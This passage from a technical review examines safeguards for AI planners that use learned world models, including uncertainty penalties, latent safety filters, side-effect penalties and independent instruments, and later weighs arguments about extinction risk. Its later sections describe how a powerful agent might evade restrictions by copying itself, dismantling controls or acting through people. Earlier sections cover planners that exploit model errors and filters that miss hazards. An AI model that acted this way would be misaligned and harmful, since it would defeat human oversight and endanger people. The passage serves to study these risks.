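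The penalty works well when the uncertain plans are also the overrated ones. In the earlier example with 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar plans, the planner usually chose an unfamiliar plan estimated at 15.5 but worth only 8. If it subtracts three standard deviations of each plan's error from that plan's estimate, the best unfamiliar estimate drops to about 6.5 and the best familiar one to about 9.8. The planner then chooses a familiar plan, worth 10, about 98% of the time.

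The guarantee limits how far a plan's real return can fall below its predicted return, but it does not ensure a good choice. Suppose the model swaps the effects of A and B in the example of the machine that action B breaks with probability 0.01. Suppose also that $u$ is exactly right, which makes it 0.01 for both actions while the machine works. Over an effective horizon of 11 steps, $\lambda$ is 10, and the penalised returns are 9.9 for B and 9.0 for A. The planner still chooses B, which really earns 10, although A would earn 11. A penalty on uncertainty can change the order of plans only if their uncertainty differs.

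Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a hard boundary. A detector marks a state and action as "known" only if it can guarantee that the model's error there is small. In training, any simulated run that reaches an unknown combination moves to a permanent halt state with a large negative reward. The method gave the best results in 12 of 20 standard test configurations. Kidambi and colleagues note that the detector depends on the amount of nearby data and the quality of the representation.

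Both ideas remain in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the MOPO penalty to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated runs at the edge of the region where the model is reliable, much as MOReL does.

Neither method prevents the damage in the toy hotplate example. The model predicts the pan's position perfectly, so $u$ is zero, the penalised reward equals the original reward, and the planner still burns the wax. Both methods also fail against a specification error when the model omits nothing, because a confident and correct prediction of harm is not penalised.

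### A filter that treats the unknown as unsafe

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) applies the idea to a safety filter. It addresses a fault that resembles the vanishing fireballs in Doom. When the paper's world model simulated a car driving into a region missing from its data, the simulated car jumped to a safe place, so an ordinary filter classified the drive as safe.

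Their filter trains several predictors of the next latent state, called an *ensemble*, on the same recordings. Where data are plentiful the predictors agree, and where data are scarce they tend to differ. The filter combines this disagreement, $u$, with the usual safety score $\ell(z)$:

$$\tilde{\ell}(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}.$$

A state now counts as a failure if it looks unsafe or if $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. The constant $\kappa$ only sets the scale. Conformal prediction sets $\epsilon$ so that the filter rarely flags familiar transitions as unfamiliar.

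In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Share filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Plus lack of knowledge | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
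| Plus predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| Plus uncertainty of both kinds | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding a measure of missing knowledge cut failures by a third but led to many more interventions. Seo and colleagues caution that the model may still mispredict a familiar transition.

The measure $u$ deliberately excludes uncertainty that comes from noise, but a quantity the world model omits can appear as noise in its predictions. In the rice experiment, all members of a camera-only ensemble trained on both full and empty bottles could predict that a given tilt sometimes spills and sometimes does not, which would keep $u$ low. A filter that reacts to predicted noise would be more cautious with the bottle, but in the block task it caused more failures and left more runs unfinished. If every bottle had been full in training, neither measure would respond.

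Caution also slows learning. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Conservatism* that a policy trained to avoid uncertain regions collects no data there, so the model never improves. They therefore give 150 of every 500 training steps to a second policy, which seeks uncertain states from which the main policy can still return to expert-like behaviour. This improved results on simulated control and navigation tasks. But the method uses the world model to decide whether a state is recoverable, so a worn bearing that the model omits would not make the second policy avoid a state.

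### Repairing the model with human judgements

A safeguard can also correct the model's errors instead of working around them. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people which of two imagined events is more realistic. People cannot easily demonstrate every correct movement of a robot, but they notice at once when an object passes through a wall.

For a single imagined step, their method reads the model's own probabilities as a forecast of the human answer. If the model gives event 0 probability $p_0$ and event 1 probability $p_1$, then

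$$P(\text{a person prefers event 0}) = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1}.$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to passing through a wall and 0.2 to stopping at it. It then predicts that a person will prefer stopping, the realistic event, only a quarter of the time. If the person chooses stopping, training on that answer raises its probability relative to that of passing through.

A person comparing trajectories has to be asked which is more realistic. If they were asked which did better at the task, they might pick the one that goes through the wall because it arrives sooner, and training would then reinforce the error.

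Each answer carries so little information that small models trained from scratch needed about a million answers to match training on 1,000 ordinary recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from an existing ensemble and asks mostly about states where its members disagree. In simulated mazes, each member was first trained on 500 transitions, and 1,600 answers were then used for repair. The figures show the average share of transitions the model predicted correctly over ten training runs.

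| Maze | Before repair | Questions chosen evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Even questioning can make a model less accurate. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it raised the pretrained model's prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered the error to 0.026.

A program with access to the true transitions answered all of these questions, so the labels had none of the mistakes that people would make. The repair experiment also measured only prediction accuracy and disagreement, so it doesn't show how much better a planner would do with the repaired model.

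RENEW suits errors that anyone watching would spot, such as the missed grasps that still carried the cube. Bhamidipaty and colleagues explicitly leave aside subtler physics such as thermodynamics. Two imagined events that differ only in the temperature of the wax look the same to a person, and the world model gives them the same probability because they share a latent state. The ensemble's members cannot disagree about the difference either, so it would not prompt RENEW to ask a person.

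### Penalties for side effects

Uncertainty penalties and RENEW do not change the objective. Side-effect penalties add a term to it that discourages changes to the world in general, which is meant to protect whatever the designers forgot to include.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). Let $N_\pi(s;y)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from state $s$ to state $y$. The *reachability* of $y$ from $s$ is

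$$\mathcal{R}(s;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(s;y)}\big],$$

which is close to 1 for a state the agent can reach quickly and 0 for one it can never reach. When $\gamma_r$ tends to 1, only the chance of ever arriving matters. The penalty compares the present state $s_t$ with a baseline $b_t$, the state that would have followed from doing nothing, and averages the losses over all states:

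$$d(s_t;b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\{0,\ \mathcal{R}(b_t;y) - \mathcal{R}(s_t;y)\}.$$

Suppose a robot has to drive to a dock while carrying a tank of water that nobody can refill. Dumping the water lets it arrive sooner, for a discounted reward of 1 instead of 0.9. There are four states, because the robot is at the start or the dock and the tank is full or empty. With a full tank the robot can eventually reach all four, but with an empty one it can reach only two. If the penalty is the share of states that an action makes unreachable, the penalty for dumping is $2/4 = 0.5$. Subtracting it leaves a score of 0.5 for dumping and 0.9 for keeping the water, so the robot keeps it.

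If the encoder omits the tank, only two latent states remain, the start and the dock, and the robot can reach each from the other with or without water. The penalty for dumping the water is therefore zero, and the robot dumps it.

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, measures the loss by what the agent could still achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer picks some auxiliary rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return the agent could get if it took action $a$ now and then pursued $R_i$ alone. With $a_0$ as the action of doing nothing, one version of the penalised reward is

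$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}.$$

Suppose the robot has a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step that starts with a full tank, and a discount factor of 0.9. If it does nothing, it can still collect a discounted auxiliary reward of 10. If it dumps the water, it collects only the 1 for the current step. The relative change is 0.9, so with $\lambda = 1$ dumping scores 0.1 and keeping the water scores 0.9.

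The designers knew about the tank in that example, but AUP does not always need such knowledge. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that randomly generated auxiliary rewards also led to careful and effective behaviour in small grid worlds, where AUP compared well with a method that preserves reachability. This is probably because many goals need the same things, so a robot that runs its battery flat, for example, can pursue almost none of them.

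### An auxiliary reward built on a learned encoding

In a larger world, learning how well the agent could pursue random rewards takes far too much data. Turner and colleagues addressed this in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They tested their method in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns reward for tasks such as building cells in marked places, and a careless move can set off changes that spread across the board.

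"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" used observations from an agent's random exploration to train an encoder that compressed each observation into one number. That number was the only auxiliary reward, and the penalty applied to actions that changed how much of it the agent could obtain. An agent trained with this penalty completed its tasks with modest overhead and avoided many side effects.

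The result shows that a very lossy encoding can still protect things it does not record, since one number cannot record every cell on a board. Disturbing a pattern may change what the encoder could output later, and the method penalises that change. The method can also protect a quantity missing from the encoding if that quantity affects what the encoder does record. Battery charge would be an example, provided the agent learns from real experience that a flat battery stops it from changing the scene.

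The penalty cannot protect a quantity that has no effect on the encoder's output within the time the discount factor covers. Two futures with the same sequence of outputs have the same auxiliary reward, whatever the wax temperature or the water level in the aquifer. SafeLife hardly tests this, because its side effects happen to cells the agent can observe.

The choice of baseline causes a separate problem when damage comes from drift. Suppose the wax in the pan on the hotplate will burn unless the robot lifts the pan now, and the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that starts with unburnt wax. Lifting the pan keeps a total auxiliary reward of 10 attainable, while doing nothing keeps only 1 attainable. AUP penalises change in either direction relative to doing nothing, so the penalty is $9\lambda$ for lifting the pan and zero for leaving it. It would therefore discourage the robot from saving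 the wax, even though the auxiliary reward represents the wax. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it would not discourage lifting the pan, but it would not penalise letting the wax burn either.

Other researchers have questioned how widely such penalties apply. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, concluded that both penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. After Turner and colleagues' SafeLife experiment, *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) still described a general measure of side effects as hard to define. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses another weakness, the fixed $\lambda$, by adjusting it during use to control the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone still has to notice those outcomes.

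### The cost of a shared latent state

A safety filter that refuses every action that might be unsafe can protect a machine from the effects of a quantity its model omits, but it can also refuse safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, by Mootz and colleagues, gives a way to measure this excess caution and is the source of the maze test with a block.

They start from recorded transitions labelled safe or hazardous and sort them into *cells* of similar latent states and actions. If a filter makes one decision per cell, it can refuse a hazard only by refusing everything else in the cell too. Let cell $j$ hold $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also holds a hazard:

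$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

A filter that can only accept or refuse whole cells must refuse every cell containing a recorded hazard if it is to accept none of them. It therefore refuses at least the overlap, which is the share of safe transitions that fall in those cells. For example, suppose three cells hold 60, 30 and 10 safe transitions and 0, 1 and 9 hazards, respectively. The filter must refuse the second and third cells, so the overlap is 40%. The single hazard in the second cell accounts for 30 of those 40 percentage points, which makes so coarse a filter impractical to deploy.

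For practical use, Mootz and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguishes transitions within a cell, and calibrated it to accept about 2% of hazards. They compared three latent states on the maze. The last column comes from runs with the planner and covers only the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach its goal.

| Latent state the filter reads | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
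|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| The planner's, retrained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| A separate encoder's, trained on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

With the separate encoder, refusals fell by half and the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter. Without a filter, 48% of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with about 7% with the separate encoder. Adding safety labels to the world model's own training changed little, so one extra loss term may not be enough to fix an omission.

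All three filters met the calibration target, but the filter that used the planner's latent state accepted block hazards at more than seven times the target rate. Conformal calibration, which also set the pouring threshold in the rice experiment, controls the average acceptance rate across all hazards. A filter can therefore meet the target by catching wall collisions, which its latent state represents, while missing many block collisions.

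The overlap figures depend on how finely the researchers divide the latent space. With twice as many latent cells, the overlap was 84–86% for the planner's latent state and 37% for the separate encoder's. The comparison covers only one simulated maze and one world model. At a looser calibration that accepted 20% of hazards, the three filters refused about the same share of safe actions.

Like the safety-readout loss on the cart, the separate encoder also needs someone to label the hazards, and in many systems the labels come from images. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the observation alone shows whether a failure has happened. Its smoother filter raised the share of tasks that a real robot arm completed safely from 38% to 80%, in tests where the failures included spilling a bag. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues,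 2025) lets a user specify what to avoid by supplying an image while the robot is running. Neither method can be set up to avoid a failure that doesn't change the image, and a separate encoder has the same limit.

### Instruments, limits and inspections

An *independent instrument*, such as a thermometer with its own alarm, is the simplest safeguard for a quantity that the AI system's sensors do not record. It bypasses the encoder, so neither a false prediction nor a poor latent state affects its reading. It detects damage from any of the three faults, but only for the quantity it measures. Its designers have to know that the quantity matters, where to measure it and what reading should trigger the alarm. They also have to connect the alarm to something that can act in time.

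Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it because the car failed to model a person there. A sensor under the chassis might have helped, but only if someone had foreseen that a person could be trapped there.

A *hardware limit* works independently of the planner. Suppose a relay on the toy hotplate cuts the power when the heat reaches level 2. The unchanged planner still optimises reward A and leaves the pan on the plate, but the heat never reaches level 3, so the real return under reward B rises from −62.9 to 10.0. On the farm, a float switch that stopped the pump early enough would protect the groundwater, as a high pump intake did in the earlier example. The designers need to know a safe limit and make sure that the planner cannot override it.

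Limits on operating values such as voltage prevent extremes better than they prevent damage that accumulates. In Reniers and colleagues' battery test, the plan that optimised only revenue wore out the cells quickly even though it stayed within their voltage limits, because wear can build up without any single extreme charge.

Google has used an outside check on AI that controls cooling in its data centres. *Safety-first AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling and Industrial Control* (2018), by engineers at Google and DeepMind, describes neural networks that used thousands of sensor readings every five minutes to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system picked the actions that would save the most energy within a set of safety constraints, and the local control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out. Human operators could take over at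 any time. The engineers also kept the optimiser within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller energy savings. This is the companies' own account. The checks cover only the conditions that the operators wrote into the constraints.

*Periodic audits* require less specific foresight. A mechanic who opens a gearbox to look at one bearing may notice unsuspected damage to another part. The farm's regularly revised objectives depend on such inspections. But the designers need to know how fast damage can develop, because the interval between inspections must be shorter than the time from the first detectable sign to serious harm.

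At the coastal aquifer, a survey after five years of full pumping would show half the water left, in time to save the rest if the farm could still change its pumps. A survey after ten years would show seawater. Self-amplifying damage leaves less time to respond, and in Mootz and colleagues' two-variable system, even an instrument ten times as sensitive would give inspectors only a little more time.

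## Whether more capable systems would avoid the harm

A critic could accept the argument so far and still expect more capable systems to avoid the harm. A robot that works unsupervised for a month has to keep its battery charged, its joints lubricated and its parts in stock, and it would keep failing if it took no account of these needs. On this view, a system that succeeds at many long tasks must in some way model whatever its success depends on, so more capable systems should omit fewer of these conditions.

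The most serious objection to the argument is that more capable systems would avoid the harm, because it predicts improvement without anyone having to design for it. *Physical AI* uses a drawer as an example. A representation used to judge whether the drawer will open can leave out its texture, but it must allow for a latch that might be holding it shut. Leaving out battery charge is like leaving out the latch, because longer tasks expose the mistake more often.

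### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gave the objection formal support. In the paper, an agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach this state, take that action, then reach another state", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the length of its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of $\delta$ if, on every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible policy.

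The theorem states that the agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$ in its environment, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, suppose that pulling a lever opens a valve with probability 0.3. Before its next 100 pulls, an agent must choose whether to aim for the valve to open at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. Its first action commits it to one of these goals. A perfect agent picks the more likely goal, which is "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 29 and "at most $k$" from 30 upwards. An observer can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which gives a rougher estimate.

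With goals 100 steps deep and a failure rate of 0.1, the error in the estimated probability of an event with an even chance is at most 0.075. For rare events, the bound can exceed the probability itself. If an action jams a machine with probability 0.01, the bound is 0.015, so the agent's choices could be consistent with a model in which jams never happen. Reducing the bound to 0.001 would take goals about 22,000 steps deep. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent need not learn improbable transitions. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not learn any transition probabilities.

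The experiments testing this idea used small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. Even so, the average error of the recovered models fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The result may therefore hold beyond the cases the proof covers, at least in environments this simple.

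### Quantities outside the tested goals

The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities, and a state that the agent observes in full. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

These assumptions exclude many of the cases the argument concerns. If the agent sees the full state, its sensors have missed nothing. If the description of a machine omits wear, its transition probabilities change as it wears out, which violates the assumption that they stay fixed. And if every state can be reached from every other, no damage is permanent, which rules out cases such as burnt wax and a salted aquifer.

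What the agent must learn also depends on the goals. The proof recovers a transition by giving the agent goals about it, so an agent need not model heat if it is never tested on goals about heat. In the toy hotplate, an agent could achieve every goal about the pan's position without any information about the pan's heat.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the requirement that the agent see everything. The extended theorem also allows random choices of action, if the failure rate is below one half. But the goals in the theorem still refer to the real state of the world, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. A camera-only robot that did well on a suitable range of goals about the wax's true temperature would have to encode how the wax heats up. The theorem does not explain how the robot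 could learn to do so.

If the goals refer to observations instead, the conclusion can fail. In the extreme case Cifuentes gives, every state looks the same and the best policy does not depend on the transition probabilities. Goals about observations are closer to current practice, since V-JEPA 2-AC's goals are photographs. Long-horizon goals of this kind would presumably require some knowledge of heat only where heat eventually changes the picture.

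*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) proves the narrower result that an agent that plans well across a range of tasks must encode an accurate model of the actions its situation *affords*, meaning those that reliably have their intended result. Picking up a block is such an action when a robot's gripper is next to the block, but not when the gripper is across the room.

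An experiment in the paper also suggests that designers who want better performance may sometimes choose to model less. In simulated block-moving tasks, a search used a language model to predict the results of actions. When the search considered every action, it found no successful outcome for three blocks within its limit of four simulations. When it considered only actions that the language model rated feasible, it needed 2.75 simulations on average. However, the experiment had only four runs per method, and the partial model left out actions, not physical quantities.

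Even where the theorem applies, it may not help a safety filter. Richens and colleagues show that a model can be reconstructed from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier theorem on causal models. A robot might therefore take account of heat in its behaviour even if its latent state holds no temperature that a filter could read.

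### Whether broad training leads to shared concepts

A related hope is that systems trained on enough data will represent the world in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that larger vision and language models match more closely in which items they represent as similar, and suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If that model also resembled people's picture of the world, a capable system might represent the things people care about without being specially trained to do so.

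The evidence for convergence is in dispute. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the usual similarity scores can rise just because the networks are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent agreement on overall structure disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items are close neighbours, but not in how far apart those items are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the overall agreement, because it calibrates the best score across many layers of a network. They consider the question of overall convergence still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) raises the further difficulty that the measures Gröger and colleagues compared differ in what they measure as well as in scale.

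Even if more capable models converged on the same representation, that would not be enough to prevent the harm. Two models trained on ordinary colour images could represent a scene identically and both omit the wax's temperature. Broad training data would also contain little about the inside of one particular gearbox.

A more theoretical approach is to work out when two models that predict equally well must have concepts that translate into each other. *Math for AI safety* describes John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on "natural latents" as a first answer. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions are for translation between models, so they too would help only with quantities that the models' data reveal.

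### Conditions that only people need

If the objection is right and a capable system models everything its success depends on, the system has an instrumental reason to protect those things, because protecting them helps it achieve its goal, but it has no such reason to protect conditions that people depend on and it does not.

On the coastal farm, a far-sighted planner with accurate predictions would preserve the aquifer to protect its own crop. But suppose a nearby village has shallower wells, which run dry while the farm still has plenty of water. The planner would have no reason to stop pumping early enough to protect the village's supply.

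The evidence for this is mostly reasoning of this kind and a few simulations. In Pan and colleagues' traffic test, for example, a car was left waiting on the slip road, and the proxy did not depend on its passengers getting anywhere. No experiment in the earlier sections compares a condition the machine needs with one that only people need, with everything else held equal, although such a test looks feasible in a simulator.

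The conditions AI systems need to keep running overlap with those people need, because present-day robots rely on people for electricity, spare parts and repairs. A system that plans far enough ahead would therefore have some reason to keep those people safe and willing to help. It would have less reason to protect people who are easier to replace.

### Representing a quantity without valuing it

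A more accurate model does not change the system's objective, so under reward A, the planner in the toy hotplate example burns the wax whether or not it can predict the damage.

This reply has the best support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems on incomplete objectives support it in theory, and Reniers and colleagues' battery test supports it on real hardware. The theorem on general agents also supports it. Its agent must do well on every goal up to a given depth, including goals that people would hate. If the environment includes an overheated motor, the agent must be about as good at causing the overheating as at preventing it, and its model of the motor does not determine which it does.

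Greater capability still helps designers fix the problem. Once a system represents a quantity reliably, they can include it in the objective if they choose to and can locate it in the system's learned representation (the pointers problem).

### Searching further from the training data

More capable systems may also search harder, which turns up plans that nobody tried while collecting the data. The model is more likely to be wrong about such plans, and leaving out a physical condition may begin to matter even if it made no difference in the recorded data.

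The evidence is mixed. The vanishing fireballs in Doom and the missed grasps in Sommer and Schilling's test both happened because the search exploited errors in the model. But retraining made the missed grasps rarer, and part of MuZero's search favours actions that its model predicts well. A more capable system may have a better model as well as a wider search. If the model improves faster than the search widens, the planner may make fewer harmful mistakes, even though it considers stranger plans.

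The theorem on general agents does not guarantee that an agent's model is accurate enough for long plans. At a depth of 100 and a failure rate of 0.1, it allows an error of 0.075 on a single transition. With an error that large, the safe-horizon formula rules out reversals greater than 1 only over fewer than five steps. This comparison is rough, because both results concern worst cases and depth counts subgoals rather than time steps. A real agent's model could be far more accurate than the theorem requires.

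### What a model of extinction would need

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, use the name "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" for the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The version they study concerns unlimited optimisation, so it does not predict what any actual system will do.

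They set out a typical argument for the hypothesis:

1. People cannot specify their values perfectly, because it is hard to express ideas such as "happiness" or "being alive" in terms of physics.
2. A misspecified goal gives an agent a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can modify or dismantle almost anything for resources.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment.
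4. Restrictions would not stop a sufficiently powerful agent. It could act through people or organisations, build tools or copies of itself, dismantle the restrictions, or do something that nobody foresaw.

Kovarik and colleagues then ask what a formal model must contain to be useful for testing this argument. They compare the problem to a dispute about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot settle that dispute, however good it is in other ways. Their conditions are as follows.

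| Condition | An example that falls short |
|---|---|
| The designers built or chose the model as a reasonably accurate picture of the thing they are studying | Chess as a model of medieval war |
| Things people care about are not basic elements of the model | An agent with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The agent can modify or dismantle almost any part of the environment | A virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
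| Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which only the boat can crash |
| The environment gives the agent at least one way around restrictions | *The Sims*, as far as other agents are concerned, because its characters react too inflexibly |
| Experts can find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal | A simulation of the whole world under Newton's laws |

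The fifth condition is met if the environment contains other agents or powerful processes that respond flexibly, allows the agent to copy itself, contains every mechanism that restricts the agent, or behaves in ways its designer did not know about. These four cases match the last step of the argument.

A model too complex to solve can still be useful for experiments, but it cannot support a proof. Each of the other conditions seems to make a model much more complex, so meeting them all while keeping it solvable may be extremely hard. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that if the danger is real, scientists might be unable to discover it with current methods.

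The small-scale results fall well short of these conditions. The farm model treats crop and groundwater as basic quantities that people value directly, and the general theorem behind it treats its quantities the same way. The simulated cart can run off its track but cannot dismantle it. These models are informative about depletion and drift, which they were designed to study, but they are not evidence for or against extinction.

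### Machinery that maintains itself

Another large-scale argument does not assume a misspecified goal. Remmelt Ellen presents it in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, having developed it with Forrest Landry. It concerns artificial general intelligence that maintains and reproduces its own hardware, and a process Ellen calls *substrate-needs convergence*. The substrate is the physical material the system runs on.

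Hardware wears out, so a self-sufficient system has to run the mines, chemical plants and factories that make its replacement parts. Over time its parts and code change. Some changes happen to affect the surroundings in ways that help the changed components last or multiply, and those components become more common. This is natural selection, and it would happen even if no part of the system planned it. Ellen argues that the system's controls could not detect and correct most of these effects. Correction might make matters worse, because the harmful variants that remain would be those the controls cannot detect.

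According to Ellen, making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400°C and computing works best in extreme cold, while people survive only in a narrow range between the two. Ellen concludes that the environment becomes uninhabitable for people as selection shifts it towards what machines need. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

A commenter on the essay disputes most of these steps. Deliberate engineering already works much faster than selection, and many copies of a system could check one another and shut down any that became corrupted. An AI that shared human aims could also notice the danger and avoid it by changing its hardware, moving its industry to other planets or, as a last resort, switching itself off. Any one of these would refute the claim that extinction is unavoidable.

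Ellen replies that selection acts on every physical interaction, while designers consider only a few. A camera took far less time to develop than an eye, but it does not heal or clean itself. Methods that catch a flipped bit do not extend to errors in a neural network or in a chain of factories. A system made of living tissue would not be the standardised machinery that the argument concerns. Ellen also says that anyone who assumes an AI that shares human aims is assuming the point in dispute.

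That last reply has some force, but Ellen still has to show that control must fail. The step from "no controller can track every effect" to "people die" needs more support. Mootz and colleagues' analysis shows that an untracked quantity can settle back by itself or do only limited damage, so the argument needs an effect that grows, harms people and escapes correction. A controller also doesn't have to trace every cause, because a thermometer shows that the air is getting hotter whatever is heating it. Ellen accepts that instruments can measure temperature and pressure but claims that countless subtler conditions would escape control, without naming one that would be fatal to people.

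The essay contains no experiment and no calculation to support the 500-year estimate. In the wax experiment, by contrast, Kim and colleagues could identify the missing quantity, add a sensor for it and count how often the robot lifted the pan.
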